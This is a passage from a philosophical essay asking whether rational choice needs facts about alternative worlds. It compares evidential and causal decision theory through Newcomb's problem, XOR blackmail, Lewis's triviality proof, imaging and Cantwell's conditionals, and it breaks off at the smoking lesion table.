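In Jeffrey's theory, an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. The student who wonders whether to study can make "I study" true and can only hope for "I pass", but the theory treats the two alike. Each has a probability, and each has a desirability, which is the utility the student expects given that the proposition is true:

Des(A) = Σ P(w | A) × u(w)

Here w ranges over the complete ways the world may be, and u(w) is the utility of w. EDT's formula for Newcomb's problem is the same formula with the worlds grouped by state.

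The student's credences gave him a 0.8 chance of passing given that he studies and 0.4 given that he doesn't. Suppose that passing is worth 10 to him and studying costs him 2:

- studying: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−2) = 6
- not studying: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4

So he should study. He can value "I pass" in the same way. Two thirds of his credence in passing lies in worlds where he has studied, so the desirability of passing is 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 10, or about 8.7. Desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, whether or not he can do anything about it. *Can you control the past?* summarises EDT as the advice to pick whichever act you would be happiest to learn you had picked.

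Before he gets any news, the student has credence 0.5 in studying and expects a value of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5. This is the average of his acts' values, weighted by his credence in each act, so it can't be higher than the value of the best act or lower than that of the worst. One objection to EDT depends on this.

### The replacement claim

With Jeffrey's theory in hand, one can argue that choice does not need alternative worlds:

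1. To choose, an agent needs only a ranking of its acts.
2. The expected utility conditional on each act provides a ranking.
3. These expectations come from one probability function over ways the actual world may be.

It follows that an agent can choose well without there being any fact about what would have happened if it had acted otherwise.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, explain the reasoning behind the second premise. To know how much utility you would get from an act A, you need only look at worlds where you do A, and the probability of a state K among those worlds is P(K | A). They admit that this can also seem strange, because the act may come too late to affect K.

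Causal theorists consider the same worlds as evidential theorists but weight them differently. In the blog post *Why would you do that?*, a defender of CDT also compares the average value of the worlds where one does A with that of the worlds where one does B, but his weights are the credences one has on the "subjunctive supposition" of the act, that is, on supposing that one *were* to do it. For finding the million after taking both of Newcomb's boxes, EDT's weight was 1% and CDT's was 50%. Someone who doubts that there are facts about alternative worlds will naturally prefer the 1%, since it requires only the agent's opinions about which world it is in.

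### Deciding as finding out

In *Decisions are not about changing the world*, the forum author shminux (2018) goes further and drops the claim that agents change anything. He argues that, as far as we know from physics, we are automata, and that when we seem to make a choice, we are discovering which possible world is the actual one. He compares us to passengers in a car who keep updating their map of the landscape ahead, and whose predictions are often so accurate that they feel as if they were driving.

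On this view, Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is trivial. There are two possible worlds, one where the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000 and one where it takes both and gets $1,000. There is no world where it takes both and also gets the $1,000,000.

He treats a version of the prisoner's dilemma in the same way. Twins sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The twins know they reason alike, so shminux lists a world where both cooperate and a world where both defect. He thinks a world where they differ is as impossible as one where 1 = 2.

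One commenter objected that the comparison with a car works against him, because cars have steering wheels and drivers really steer with them. A short forum post, *Learning can be deciding*, makes the related point that you have to study the atmosphere to find out whether it will rain in Paris at midnight, but you can find out whether you will blink in the next five seconds by deciding to blink. So even if deciding is a way of learning about the world, the student learns whether he will study by comparing the options, not by waiting to see, and the comparison partly determines whether he studies.

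The claim that conditional probabilities can replace talk of alternative worlds assumes only that the agent regards each of its acts as an open possibility until it decides. Someone who thinks that we really do control what happens can accept that assumption.

### Which worlds go on the list?

In the twins' case, the choice of which worlds to list settles whether cooperating is better. A causal theorist would include the worlds where the twins differ, because neither twin's act affects the other's. An evidentialist has a reason to leave those worlds out, because the twins have zero credence in them, and without them cooperating is obviously better. If the twins were only 99% likely to agree, all four combinations would be possible, and the recommendation would depend on how they were weighted, which the two theories disagree about.

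The worlds on the list also need not be options. In another of shminux's examples, an absent-minded driver comes to an intersection where he can exit, for a payoff of 0, or continue. At the next intersection, he can exit for a payoff of 4 or continue for 1. He can't tell the intersections apart or remember whether he has already passed one. The post lists three worlds, with payoffs 0, 4 and 1, and adds that we learn which is actual by watching the driver.

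This does not help the driver, who would like the 4 but cannot choose it. He gets 0 if he always exits and 1 if he always continues. If he continues with probability q at each intersection, his expected value is 4q(1 − q) + q², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 when q is 2/3. To find that maximum, he has to list the rules he could follow instead of the places where he could end up.

When a reader asked how to get from a problem's description to the list of worlds, shminux replied that he was not proposing a decision theory, only observing which worlds have what utility. That is consistent with his view of choice, but anyone who wants advice must supply their own rule for deriving the worlds from the description.

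### XOR blackmail

Conditional probability gives only an incomplete version of that rule, in which we include every world in which the agent has some credence and weight it by its probability given the act. A case called XOR blackmail, from a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, shows that this is not enough. ("XOR" means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two things is true.) shminux discusses the case.

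A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. The chance that it does is p. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these holds:

- there are no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter
- there are termites, and she will not pay on receiving it

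The letter explains all this. The predictor has no influence over the termites, only over who gets a letter.

| | Termites (chance p) | No termites (chance 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay if she got the letter | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse if she got the letter | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing |

Suppose first that no letter has come and she is working out what sort of person it would be best to be. Each row gives an expected loss:

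- paying: $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p)
- refusing: $1,000,000p

Refusing is better by $1,000(1 − p), whatever the value of p. If p is 0.01, then out of a thousand owners who would pay, about ten have termites, and the other 990 receive letters and pay $990,000 in total. Out of a thousand who would refuse, about ten also have termites, and only those ten get letters, but none of them pays.

Now suppose she has received the letter. Two of the four cells contain no letter, so she can cross them out. If she pays, she is in the top right cell and loses $1,000. If she refuses, she is in the bottom left cell and loses $1,000,000. Her conditional expectation therefore favours paying by $999,000. But the cells she crossed out hold the worst result for payers and the best result for refusers, so she is comparing payers who were lucky with refusers who were not.

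Both calculations use conditional probabilities from the same probability function. The first uses the credences she had beforehand and conditions on a policy, a rule about what to do if a letter comes. The second conditions on an act and everything she now knows. Standard EDT uses the second calculation and recommends paying, although an hour earlier it would have recommended spending up to $990 on a device that stopped her from paying. CDT recommends refusing even after the letter arrives, because her choice doesn't affect whether there are termites.

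shminux refuses as well, because he lists the worlds from before the letter. He complains that asking what she should do after it arrives assumes that she still has a choice by then. On his view of physics, though, she has no more choice before the letter than after it, so this can't be a reason to begin the list at the earlier time.

The replacement claim is therefore incomplete without a rule for what to condition on. If she conditions on the letter, every world in the calculation is one she might be living in, in line with the third premise, and she pays. If she sticks to the earlier calculation, she refuses, but she gives weight to worlds without a letter while she is holding one. The letter rules those worlds out, and the claim was attractive partly because it dispensed with such worlds.

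### The computer that is best left alone

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, an article in the journal *Ergo*, attacks the third premise with an example that involves no predictors. You have a computer that mostly works but sometimes freezes. There is no repair shop nearby and you know nothing about computers. You should obviously leave it alone, and the reasons seem to be these:

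- Claim 1: leaving it alone won't change the probability that it works.
- Claim 2: trying to repair it will lower that probability.

You can reach the conclusion from these two claims without precise probabilities. Vassend argues that EDT cannot represent this inference, because the natural translations of the claims into conditional probabilities are inconsistent with each other. Claim 1 becomes P(works | leave it) = P(works), and Claim 2 becomes P(works | tinker) < P(works).

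P(works) has to be an average of the probabilities given each act, by the same averaging property that made the student's prior expectation 5. So one of these probabilities can't equal P(works) while all the others are below it, because they would then average to less than P(works). Say you expect the computer to work next week with probability 2/3 if you leave it and 1/2 if you tinker, and you have credence 0.1 that you will tinker. Then P(works) is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.65, which is less than 2/3, so Claim 1 is false.

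Many philosophers deny that agents have credences about what they are about to do. Vassend requires only that one *could* add such credences without contradiction. For example, it would be irrational to give yourself a 0.2 chance of passing a test if you study, 0.2 if you don't, and 0.9 overall, because no credences about studying fit those numbers.

Vassend's proof omits one case. If the added credences assign probability 1 to leaving the computer alone, then P(works) equals P(works | leave it), and both claims can be true. EDT then needs a value for P(works | tinker) even though tinkering has probability zero, but Vassend already allows conditional probabilities that are not defined as ratios of unconditional probabilities. So he has shown that an evidentialist can accept both claims only if their credences are consistent with certainty that they will not tinker, which is still awkward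 for someone who has yet to decide.

The version of CDT that Vassend prefers has no such difficulty. In it, an act can be an intervention, which in Pearl's sense means setting a variable from outside. Suppose the computer works whenever a part matches a hidden condition. The condition has two equally likely states, and the part normally adjusts to it 90% of the time. Left alone, the computer works with probability 0.9. If you force the part into one position, it no longer adjusts, and the probability falls to 0.5. Going to the cinema is not an intervention on the computer, so the probability that it works stays at 0.9, and both claims are true.

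An evidentialist could reply by giving up Claim 1 and saying that leaving the computer alone makes it slightly *more* likely to work than you previously thought, 0.667 rather than 0.65. Vassend objects that if the computer has frozen about once every three weeks, it is natural to set your prior probability that it will work next week at 2/3, but the evidentialist can't do that without first considering how likely they are to interfere.

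This drawback seems minor. The record of past freezes comes from weeks in which you left the computer alone, so it is evidence about how the computer behaves when you leave it alone. An evidentialist can use that record to set P(works | leave it) at 2/3, set P(works | tinker) lower, and get the right advice by comparing the two, without using the overall figure of 0.65.

Another reply is to let EDT use two probability functions, one for the computer considered by itself and one for the computer together with your possible acts. Vassend agrees that this works mathematically, but he sees only a causal reason for an evidentialist to want the first function. If evidentialists may use causal reasoning to set conditional probabilities whenever they like, EDT can match any verdict of CDT, and no substantive dispute remains. For instance, they could stipulate that the probability of cancer given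 smoking is whatever it would be if someone made you smoke.

That is a fair challenge to anyone who hoped to avoid causal notions altogether, but less so to someone who only wants to avoid alternative worlds. Vassend's own method uses two models, one of the undisturbed computer and one of the computer after an intervention, and neither has to describe a world where someone intervened. If he is right, a single probability function cannot capture how we reason about leaving things alone, but the second function could also be a modelling device.

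### Demski's bet against disagreement

The researcher Abram Demski thinks that counterfactuals and conditional probabilities should give an act the same value, but that we shouldn't define counterfactuals in terms of conditional probabilities. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he suggests that if people had insisted on finding the objectively correct belief for every situation, they might never have worked out the axioms of probability, which only constrain how a person's beliefs fit together. He proposes treating counterfactuals as subjective too, and looking for the constraints that separate rational ones from irrational ones.

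One easy constraint on counterfactuals is that if you believe B would lead to A, and you do B, then A should happen. This lets you test a counterfactual about an act by performing the act. It does not limit what you may believe about acts you don't perform, and an agent who satisfies it can still take both of Newcomb's boxes.

Demski adds the constraint that an agent's counterfactual expectation for an act should equal its conditional expectation for that act. He argues for this with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. He gave a first version of the argument in *Dutch-Booking CDT* and tightened it later.

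The undecided agent in Newcomb's problem can serve as the bookmaker's victim. It has credence 0.5 in each act, and the predictor is 99% accurate, so its conditional expectation for taking only the opaque box is $990,000 and its causal expectation is $500,000. The bookmaker offers it a contract that is void if it takes both boxes. If it takes only the opaque box, it receives $500 if the box is full and pays $500 if the box is empty.

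1. Before choosing, the agent values the contract by its ordinary credences. Given that it takes one box, the contract is worth 0.99 × $500 − 0.01 × $500 = $490. There is a 0.5 chance that it will take one box, so the contract is worth $245 overall. The agent gladly buys it for $10.
2. As the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for $5. The agent now evaluates its acts causally, with the chance of a full box fixed at 0.5. If it takes one box, the contract is worth 0.5 × $500 − 0.5 × $500 = $0. If it takes both, the contract is void. In either case $5 is better than nothing, so the agent sells.

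It has lost $5 whatever it does and whatever is in the box. An evidential agent that chose one box would still value the contract at $490 and keep it. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have published related work in *The Philosophical Quarterly*.

A causal theorist may answer that the agent knows more at the second step, since it is considering a particular act. Demski replies that considering an act is not the same as learning that one will do it, and that the agent observes nothing new between the two offers. The agent can also foresee that it will want to sell in every case, so it should not have bought the contract. The bookmaker knows nothing that the agent doesn't. It needs only the agent's two expectations and the agent's credence in the act, and doesn't have to predict the choice.

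Some readers worried that the contract might itself influence the choice. Demski answers that the stakes can be arbitrarily small, and that Dutch book arguments always assume that accepting a bet changes nothing else. He grants that this answer is not completely convincing.

Demski concedes that the argument has less force against an agent that already knows what it will do. If the agent is certain to take both boxes, a contract on taking one is worthless from the start, so the agent won't pay for it. His constraint then applies only to the act the agent will perform, and the two theories usually agree about that act. But he thinks that real agents are rarely certain of their acts, and that a theory of rational choice should also be a good guide for those who are unsure.

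A comment on *Dutch-Booking CDT* raises a harder case, in which the agent is unsure what it will do only because accidents can happen. It can go left or right and slightly prefers left, so it will go right only if a cosmic ray disrupts its workings. If that disruption would require expensive repairs, the agent's conditional expectation for going right is terrible, because nearly all its credence in going right comes from worlds where it has been damaged. Yet it would be fine if it went right on purpose. Forcing its counterfactual expectation to match the conditional one would therefore give it a bad reason to avoid going right.

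The natural repair is to condition on *choosing* right instead of on ending up there. This works, and the two expectations can agree again, if the agent has at least a little credence that it will choose right. An agent that is sure it won't has zero credence in that proposition, so it can't condition on it. As with the letter about the termites, the result depends on exactly which proposition A we condition on in P(K | A).

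### Equal in value but separately computed

Demski keeps counterfactual expectations, even though it would be simplest to use only conditional ones if the two should always agree. His main reason is a puzzle called Troll Bridge, in which an agent that reasons from conditionals decides not to cross a bridge it could safely cross. He wants the two expectations to match in situations that really arise, but to be able to differ within hypothetical reasoning. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he says he has not yet constructed a theory that does this.

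Agents get no feedback about acts they don't perform, which is part of the difficulty. Demski imagines an agent that repeatedly plays Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds either $10 or nothing. The agent considers two hypotheses about its acts. On the physical hypothesis, the contents are fixed, so taking both boxes is always worth $1 more than taking one. On the logical hypothesis, taking one box is worth $10 and taking both is worth $1.

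Suppose that the agent mostly believes the physical hypothesis and is evenly split about what it will do, so it expects $5 from taking one box and $6 from taking both. Whichever it does, it can explain the result without giving up the physical hypothesis. If it takes one box, it gets $10, which seems to support the logical hypothesis, but it can conclude that the box happened to be full and that taking both would have got it $11. Nothing it later observes about that round will show otherwise. If it takes both and gets $1, it can conclude that the box was empty and that taking one would have got it nothing.

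Conditional bets work differently. When the agent takes one box, the bookmaker cancels every bet conditional on its taking both and returns the stakes, so nobody wins or loses money on a claim that will never be checked. The remaining bets concern acts the agent performed, and over many uncertain rounds they favour the logical hypothesis. Demski therefore hopes to find rules under which counterfactual expectations approach conditional ones wherever the agent gets good feedback. Such an agent would still have opinions about what its other acts would lead to, but they would be tested only when it performed those acts.

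Agreement between the two expectations would not help the homeowner. With the letter in her hand, she would value paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000 under both, so she would pay. Demski treats XOR blackmail as a separate problem of updateless choice, where she would keep to her earlier policy. But he has also doubted this separation. In *CDT=EDT=UDT* (UDT is updateless decision theory), he writes that he had kept his account of counterfactuals simple by attributing every hard case to updatelessness, and that once he questioned this, it seemed very likely wrong.

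## Is a conditional probability the probability of a fact about another world?

Demski wants an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations to agree even though the agent works them out separately. They would agree automatically if a conditional probability were a credence in a conditional. The student's 0.8 probability of passing given that he studies might be his credence in the proposition "if I study, I pass". EDT and Stalnaker's version of CDT would then use the same numbers, and those numbers would be credences about a fact, perhaps one about another world.

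### Stalnaker's hope

*Probability and Conditionals* (Stalnaker 1970) builds a theory of conditionals on this idea. Stalnaker starts from the betting principle that someone whose credence in a proposition is r should be willing to bet on it at odds of r to 1 − r. A conditional probability gives the odds for a conditional bet, which both sides call off if the condition turns out false.

A conditional bet always pays the same as a pair of ordinary bets. Suppose the student stakes $1 on passing, on condition that he studies. At fair odds he gets back $1.25 if he studies and passes, nothing if he studies and fails, and his $1 if he doesn't study. He could instead put 50 cents on "I study and pass" and 50 cents on "I don't study". His credences in these are 0.4 and 0.5, so at fair odds the first bet returns $1.25 if it wins and the second returns $1. He ends up with the same amount in every case.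 So far, his conditional credence of 0.8 involves only his opinions about what will actually happen.

Stalnaker then added a new kind of proposition, "if A, B", and required its probability to equal P(B | A). He wanted the theory to cover counterfactuals too. We can know that Kennedy died in 1963 and still think he would probably have won the 1964 election if he had lived. Nobody could settle a bet on that, but Stalnaker thought this was a limitation of betting. We would not normally bet on whether Moses was an Egyptian, but we can still have a reasonable degree of belief about it.

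### Lewis's proof

David Lewis showed in 1976 that no proposition can have the probabilities that Stalnaker wanted, except in trivial cases. Write A → B for "if A, B". The proof has three assumptions:

- A → B is a proposition, and it is the same proposition whatever the agent's credences are.
- P(A → B) = P(B | A) for every set of credences an agent could have, as long as A has a positive probability.
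- Agents can learn by conditioning. If P is a possible set of credences, then so are P given B and P given not-B.

Take any A and B for which "A and B" and "A and not-B" both have positive probability.

1. P(A → B) = P(A → B | B) × P(B) + P(A → B | not-B) × P(not-B). This holds for any proposition.
2. P(A → B | B) = P(B | A and B) = 1. This applies the second assumption to the credences of an agent who has learned B.
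3. P(A → B | not-B) = P(B | A and not-B) = 0, for an agent who has learned not-B.
4. Putting these values into line 1 gives P(A → B) = P(B).
5. But P(A → B) is also P(B | A), so P(B | A) = P(B).

B is therefore independent of A, for almost any A and B. The student's credence in passing is 0.6 overall and 0.8 given that he studies, but the proof implies that these are equal. In Newcomb's problem, a full box would be no more likely given that the agent takes one box than given that it takes both, so nobody could believe that the predictor was any good.

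### Ways around the proof

One might object that B and not-B cannot both be the whole of what someone learns, because evidence is usually specific and the negation of something specific is vague. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, accepted this objection and gave a new proof in which the agent learns one of a finite list of specific reports. Suppose the student will learn his exact mark. His credence in "if I study, I get 73" must go to 1 if the mark is 73 and to 0 if it is anything else. So before he learns the mark, his credence in the conditional must equal his unconditional credence in getting 73.

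A cautious person might never become completely certain of any evidence. Lewis has another proof for this case, and the student example illustrates why it works. Suppose a rumour raises the student's credence in passing from 0.6 to 0.7, and a second rumour raises it to 0.8, while his credences given a pass and given a fail stay the same. His credence in any fixed proposition must then change by the same amount at each step. But his probability of passing given that he studies rises from 0.800 to 0.862 and then to 0.914. Since the second increase is smaller than the first, this conditional probability can't be his credence in a fixed proposition.

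Lewis's proofs assume that A → B expresses a fixed proposition. He admits that they do not rule out the view that it expresses different propositions for people with different credences. On that view, line 2 of the proof fails, because the student means something else by "if I study, I pass" once he knows that he has passed. But then there is no longer a single fact about studying and passing for the student and his teacher to disagree about.

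Another way to avoid the problem is to say that some conditionals are neither true nor false. *Conditionals in Causal Decision Theory* (Cantwell 2012) takes this view of conditionals about settled matters. After the exam, a friend with the same credences as the student might say, "If he studied, he passed." This is true if he studied and passed, false if he studied and failed, and has no truth value if he didn't study. Cantwell defines its probability as the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it has a truth value. That gives 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8, as Stalnaker hoped.

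In this case, line 1 fails. The friend's conditional still has probability 1 given a pass and 0 given a fail. But to average these, the friend has to weight them by the probability of a pass among the cases where the conditional has a truth value, which is 0.8, instead of the overall 0.6. Schwarz defends a similar, unfinished proposal of Lewis's, in which one conditions on whatever a sentence presupposes before giving it a probability. He argues, against Nolan, that the triviality proofs do not refute it.

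Neither response makes the 0.8 a credence in a fact about another world. For Cantwell, the friend's conditional is true only if the student actually studied and passed. In worlds where he didn't study, it has no truth value.

### A larger conclusion from the same proof

All of this suits the device view. Its defenders can say that a conditional probability is a ratio between two credences about the actual world, which is useful for choosing but describes no further fact. A realist about counterfactuals can also accept the proof. It is compatible with there being facts about what would have happened, and with our having credences in them, but it shows that those credences are not, in general, conditional probabilities. The realist therefore needs to get them from somewhere else.

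Shaffer (2009), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, thinks the problem is much worse and affects the foundations of both EDT and CDT. He uses Savage's example of deciding whether to add a sixth egg, which may be rotten, to a bowl of five good ones. Savage assumes in his table that a rotten egg would ruin the omelette. He said that if you were unsure about that, you could split each state in two, according to whether one bad egg spoils an omelette. Shaffer argues that you need a probability for each claim about what would happen if you added the egg. The natural candidate is a conditional probability, but Lewis's proof rules that out, and Shaffer finds every substitute unsatisfactory.

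The proof alone does little to undermine either theory. EDT uses conditional probabilities without identifying them with the probabilities of conditionals. CDT has to reject Stalnaker's identity anyway, since on CDT "if I took one box, it would be full" should not have probability 0.99. So Shaffer's conclusion depends on his case against the substitutes.

One of them comes from Isaac Levi, Peter Gärdenfors and others, who hold that conditionals are policies for revising one's beliefs and have no truth values. Shaffer objects that a policy has no probability of being true, and that a person making a decision needs contingent claims about what would result. But on the device view, the person needs weights for the outcomes rather than such claims, and the weights don't have to be probabilities that something is true.

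### Imaging

Lewis proposed imaging as a substitute for conditioning. Imaging on A moves all the probability of each world where A is false to the most similar world where A is true. Worlds where A is true keep the probability they had. Conditioning instead removes the worlds where A is false and scales up the rest in proportion.

The undecided agent's four worlds in Newcomb's problem, with the same credences as before, show the difference:

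| World | Credence | After conditioning on one box | After imaging on one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on one-boxing gives a full box a probability of 0.495 / 0.5 = 0.99. Imaging moves the probability of each two-box world to the most similar one-box world, which the causal theorist says is the one with the same contents. So the 0.005 from "both boxes, full" goes to "one box, full", and the 0.495 from "both boxes, empty" goes to "one box, empty", leaving each with 0.5.

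If Stalnaker is right about counterfactuals, this is the quantity the realist was looking for. On his account, "if the agent took one box, the box would be full" is true at a world when the box is full in the nearest one-box world. Imaging moves each world's probability to its nearest one-box world, so the probability of a full box after imaging equals the probability of the counterfactual. Lewis's triviality proof does not apply, because imaging and conditioning can yield different probabilities.

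Imaging also works when A has probability zero, since probability can move to a world that had none. Conditioning can't do that.

### Does similarity bring the other worlds back?

The 0.5 depends on what we count as similar. Suppose the most important similarity between worlds is whether the predictor was right. Then "both boxes, empty", where the prediction is right, is most similar to "one box, full", and "both boxes, full" is most similar to "one box, empty". Imaging on one box now gives a probability of 0.495 + 0.495 = 0.99 for a full box, the same as conditioning gives, and taking one box has the higher expected utility under the causal formula.

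The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either ordering. A realist can say that one of them is correct because it matches what would really happen. On the device view, an ordering is a rule for moving numbers around a table, and a theorist can simply stipulate it. The four worlds are no problem for this view, since an undecided agent regards them all as open possibilities and none of them has to exist.

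But we still have to justify the rule, because the other rule gives the opposite advice. The usual justification is that the agent has no influence over what is in the box, so the contents should stay fixed. That is a claim about this room and this agent. If we can explain influence without counterfactuals, then imaging can be purely a modelling device. But if "no influence" means that the contents would have been the same whatever the agent did, then the similarity ordering depends on the counterfactual facts that the device view was meant to avoid.

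Shaffer has a different objection to imaging, which is that it leads to an infinite regress. The agent only pretends to revise its beliefs, because it does not become certain of A. So, he argues, to find the revised probability of B, the agent must first know what it would believe if it were certain of A. That is another counterfactual, which also needs imaging, and so on.

This doesn't seem right. We found the 0.5 above by adding 0.495 and 0.005, without forecasting anybody's state of mind. An agent can work out an image from its present credences and a similarity ordering, just as it can work out a conditional probability without predicting how it would react to the news. Shaffer has a stronger complaint that nobody has satisfactorily said what makes a revision minimal, which is the problem of the two orderings again.

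### When nothing settles what would have happened

So far each world has had exactly one most similar world where the agent acts differently, except in the $100 bet on a coin toss. In that bet no single world was most similar, so Stalnaker's formula gave both losses zero weight.

Cantwell points out a related fault. "If I took the bet, I would lose $99 or $100" has probability 1, although the conditionals for $99 and for $100 each have probability 0. So the bet is worth at most −$99 if we list the single outcome "lose at least $99", but zero if we list "lose $99" and "lose $100" separately. The theory is incoherent, because it makes the value of the bet depend on how finely we list the outcomes.

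Stalnaker avoided the problem by assuming that one of "if A, B" and "if A, not-B" is always true, a principle called conditional excluded middle. Shaffer cites W. V. Quine's counterexample about the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi. If they had been compatriots, would they have been Italian? Neither answer seems true. At least three repairs do not require an answer to questions like this.

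- Lewis's dependency hypotheses need only say what the *chances* would be. If the agent took the bet, the chance of heads would be 0.5, so the bet is worth 0.5 × (−$99) + 0.5 × (−$100) = −$99.50.
- Howard Sobel and James Joyce let imaging split a world's probability among several worlds. Half of it goes to a world where the agent bets and the coin lands heads, and half to one where it lands tails.
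- Stalnaker's later theory has many rules for picking the nearest world, and a conditional is determinately true only if it comes out true under all of them. Cantwell lets the agent spread its credence over the rules. If rules with half the credence pick heads, the conditional gets probability 0.5.

All three value the bet at −$99.50, but they differ when the chances are indeterminate as well. Gallow quotes an example of Joyce's in which you have one more child than you ever actually will. Joyce thinks the question of what chance she has of becoming a dentist has no answer. Lewis admitted misgivings about assuming that such questions always have one, and Cantwell sees nothing in Lewis's theory of counterfactuals to support the assumption. If the chance is 0.4 in one of the nearest worlds and 0.5 in another, then "the chance would be 0.4" and "the chance would be 0.5" are both false, so the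 problem with the coin arises again for the chances themselves.

Joyce himself requires only that the imaged probability of an outcome be at least the agent's expectation of its counterfactual chance, and at most 1 minus the agent's expectation of the chance that it doesn't happen. If no claim about the dentist's chance is true, both expectations are zero, so the imaged probability can be any number from 0 to 1.

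This case fits the device view rather well. The agent can use what she knows about how many people become dentists, settle on a low probability, and make the decision without supposing that the probability matches anything in a world where the child exists. A realist who agrees with Joyce has to say the same, so even a realist will sometimes need weights that no counterfactual fact supplies.

### Is causal decision theory about causes or counterfactuals?

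Someone who distrusts counterfactuals might hope to state CDT in terms of causes instead. Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that CDT "properly so-called" is a different theory from counterfactual decision theory, which uses Stalnaker's formula and which he prefers. Gallow replies that every founder of CDT either used counterfactuals or, like Skyrms, accepted a version of his own theory that did.

In one of Hedden's cases, you want a window broken and don't care how. I have just thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw one too, your rock will knock mine aside and break the window itself. Counterfactually, the window would break either way, and throwing would waste some energy, so you obviously shouldn't throw. But your throw would *cause* the window to break, and doing nothing would not, so a theory that tells you to cause good results seems to recommend throwing.

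Hedden grants that all the existing formulas of CDT tell you not to throw, but objects that this makes them unfaithful to the idea behind the theory. Gallow answers by distinguishing causing an event from influencing whether it happens. Your throw would be a cause of this particular breakage, and you could be to blame for it, but *whether* you throw has no influence on *whether* the window breaks. In his view CDT has always been about influence, even if its founders sometimes wrote carelessly about "causing good results".

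The other case concerns the value of the act itself. You have an hour before dinner, and you care only about whether you go for a walk and whether dessert is cake or jello. Dinner is already made. Going for a walk doesn't cause you to go for a walk, so Hedden suggests that CDT ignores the value of the walk itself. The counterfactual theory includes it, because if you went for a walk, you would certainly go for a walk.

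Gallow shows that Lewis's formula includes it too. Say that a walk and cake are worth 4 together, either one alone is worth 2, and neither is worth 0. With credence 0.5 in cake:

- walking: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3
- staying at home: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

The formula values each act together with each state, so the pleasure of walking is already in the first sum. (Hedden has a third case, about bets on the laws of nature, where Gallow thinks that the advice depends on how one reads the counterfactuals and not on which of the two theories one holds.)

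Gallow seems to be right about the formulas, which is a problem for anyone who wants to consider only causes that actually operate. Such a person would throw rocks at a window that was about to break anyway, because seeing that the throw is pointless requires comparing it with not throwing. However, Gallow explains that Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce deliberately left room for other accounts of influence, such as accounts based on probabilities or chances. If one of those accounts works, a person who rejects counterfactual facts may still use their formulas.

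### Cantwell's open futures

Cantwell tries to state causal decision theory in ordinary conditionals while keeping it separate from any metaphysics of possible worlds. He thinks using "would" conditionals was a mistake, because they allow us to say that if the agent were to take both boxes, the predictor might have foreseen it. This is harder to say with "will" conditionals, since nobody says, "If I take both boxes, the past is different from how it actually was."

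In his theory, "will" conditionals concern only live possibilities, the futures that can still happen. Before the assassination, "if Oswald doesn't kill Kennedy, someone else will" was about several open futures. Afterwards the other futures are no longer possible, and "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is about the one past that remains.

He draws Newcomb's problem as a tree with four histories, and how he draws it determines what the agent should do. Suppose first that both acts are still possible when the agent chooses. If the box is full, then "if I take one box, I get the million" is true, whichever act the agent chooses. With the earlier credences, this conditional has probability 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5. Imaging gives the same result, and the agent should take both boxes.

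Now suppose that only one act was ever live, and the agent doesn't know which. If the agent is going to take both boxes, there is no live future in which they take one, so "if I take one box, I get the million" has no truth value. The conditional is true with probability 0.495 and false with probability 0.005, so its probability, given that it has a truth value, is 0.495 / 0.5 = 0.99. By the same causal formula, the agent should now take one box.

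Cantwell finds the same thing in a case of Andy Egan's. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose he gives credence 0.09 to being a psychopath and pressing, 0.09 to being a psychopath and not pressing, 0.002 to pressing without being a psychopath, and 0.818 to neither (these numbers are close to Cantwell's). If both acts are live, "if I press, it will turn out well" has probability 0.82, and pressing may be worth the risk. If only one act is live, its probability is 0.002 / 0.092, or about 0.02, and he should not press.

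Egan offered this as a counterexample to CDT because he thought CDT recommends an act that Paul confidently expects to end badly. Cantwell answers that the story leaves out whether Paul's acts are live. If they are, Paul should expect pressing to go well, since he probably isn't a psychopath. If they are not, Cantwell's theory gives the same verdict as Egan.

That reply undermines the separation from metaphysics. The choice of boxes by Cantwell's agent depends on whether it thinks more than one future is really possible, even though it need not believe in Lewis's universes or in nearest worlds where it chooses differently. Someone who thinks that the other acts are only entries in a table, and that no other future was ever possible, will get the same advice from Cantwell's causal theory as from EDT. They could treat both acts as possible and call this a modelling assumption, but that assumption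 would be their only reason for taking the second box.

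## Can causal advice be given without counterfactuals?

Cantwell's agent needs a view about which futures are open before it can choose a box. The statistician Philip Dawid thinks people can get good causal advice without facts about what would have happened otherwise. They only need to distinguish between an exposure that arises naturally and one that somebody sets. The smoking lesion, a standard objection to EDT, depends on this distinction.

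### The smoking lesion

In this imaginary case, smoking does not cause cancer, but some people are born with a lesion that causes cancer and makes them likely to smoke. Suppose half of a population of 1,000 have the lesion, and 80% of those with it smoke, compared with 20% of the others. The risk of cancer is 50% with the lesion and 10% without it, whether or not the person smokes.

| | Smokers | Cancers among smokers | Non-smokers | Cancers among non-smokers |
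|---|---|---|---|---|
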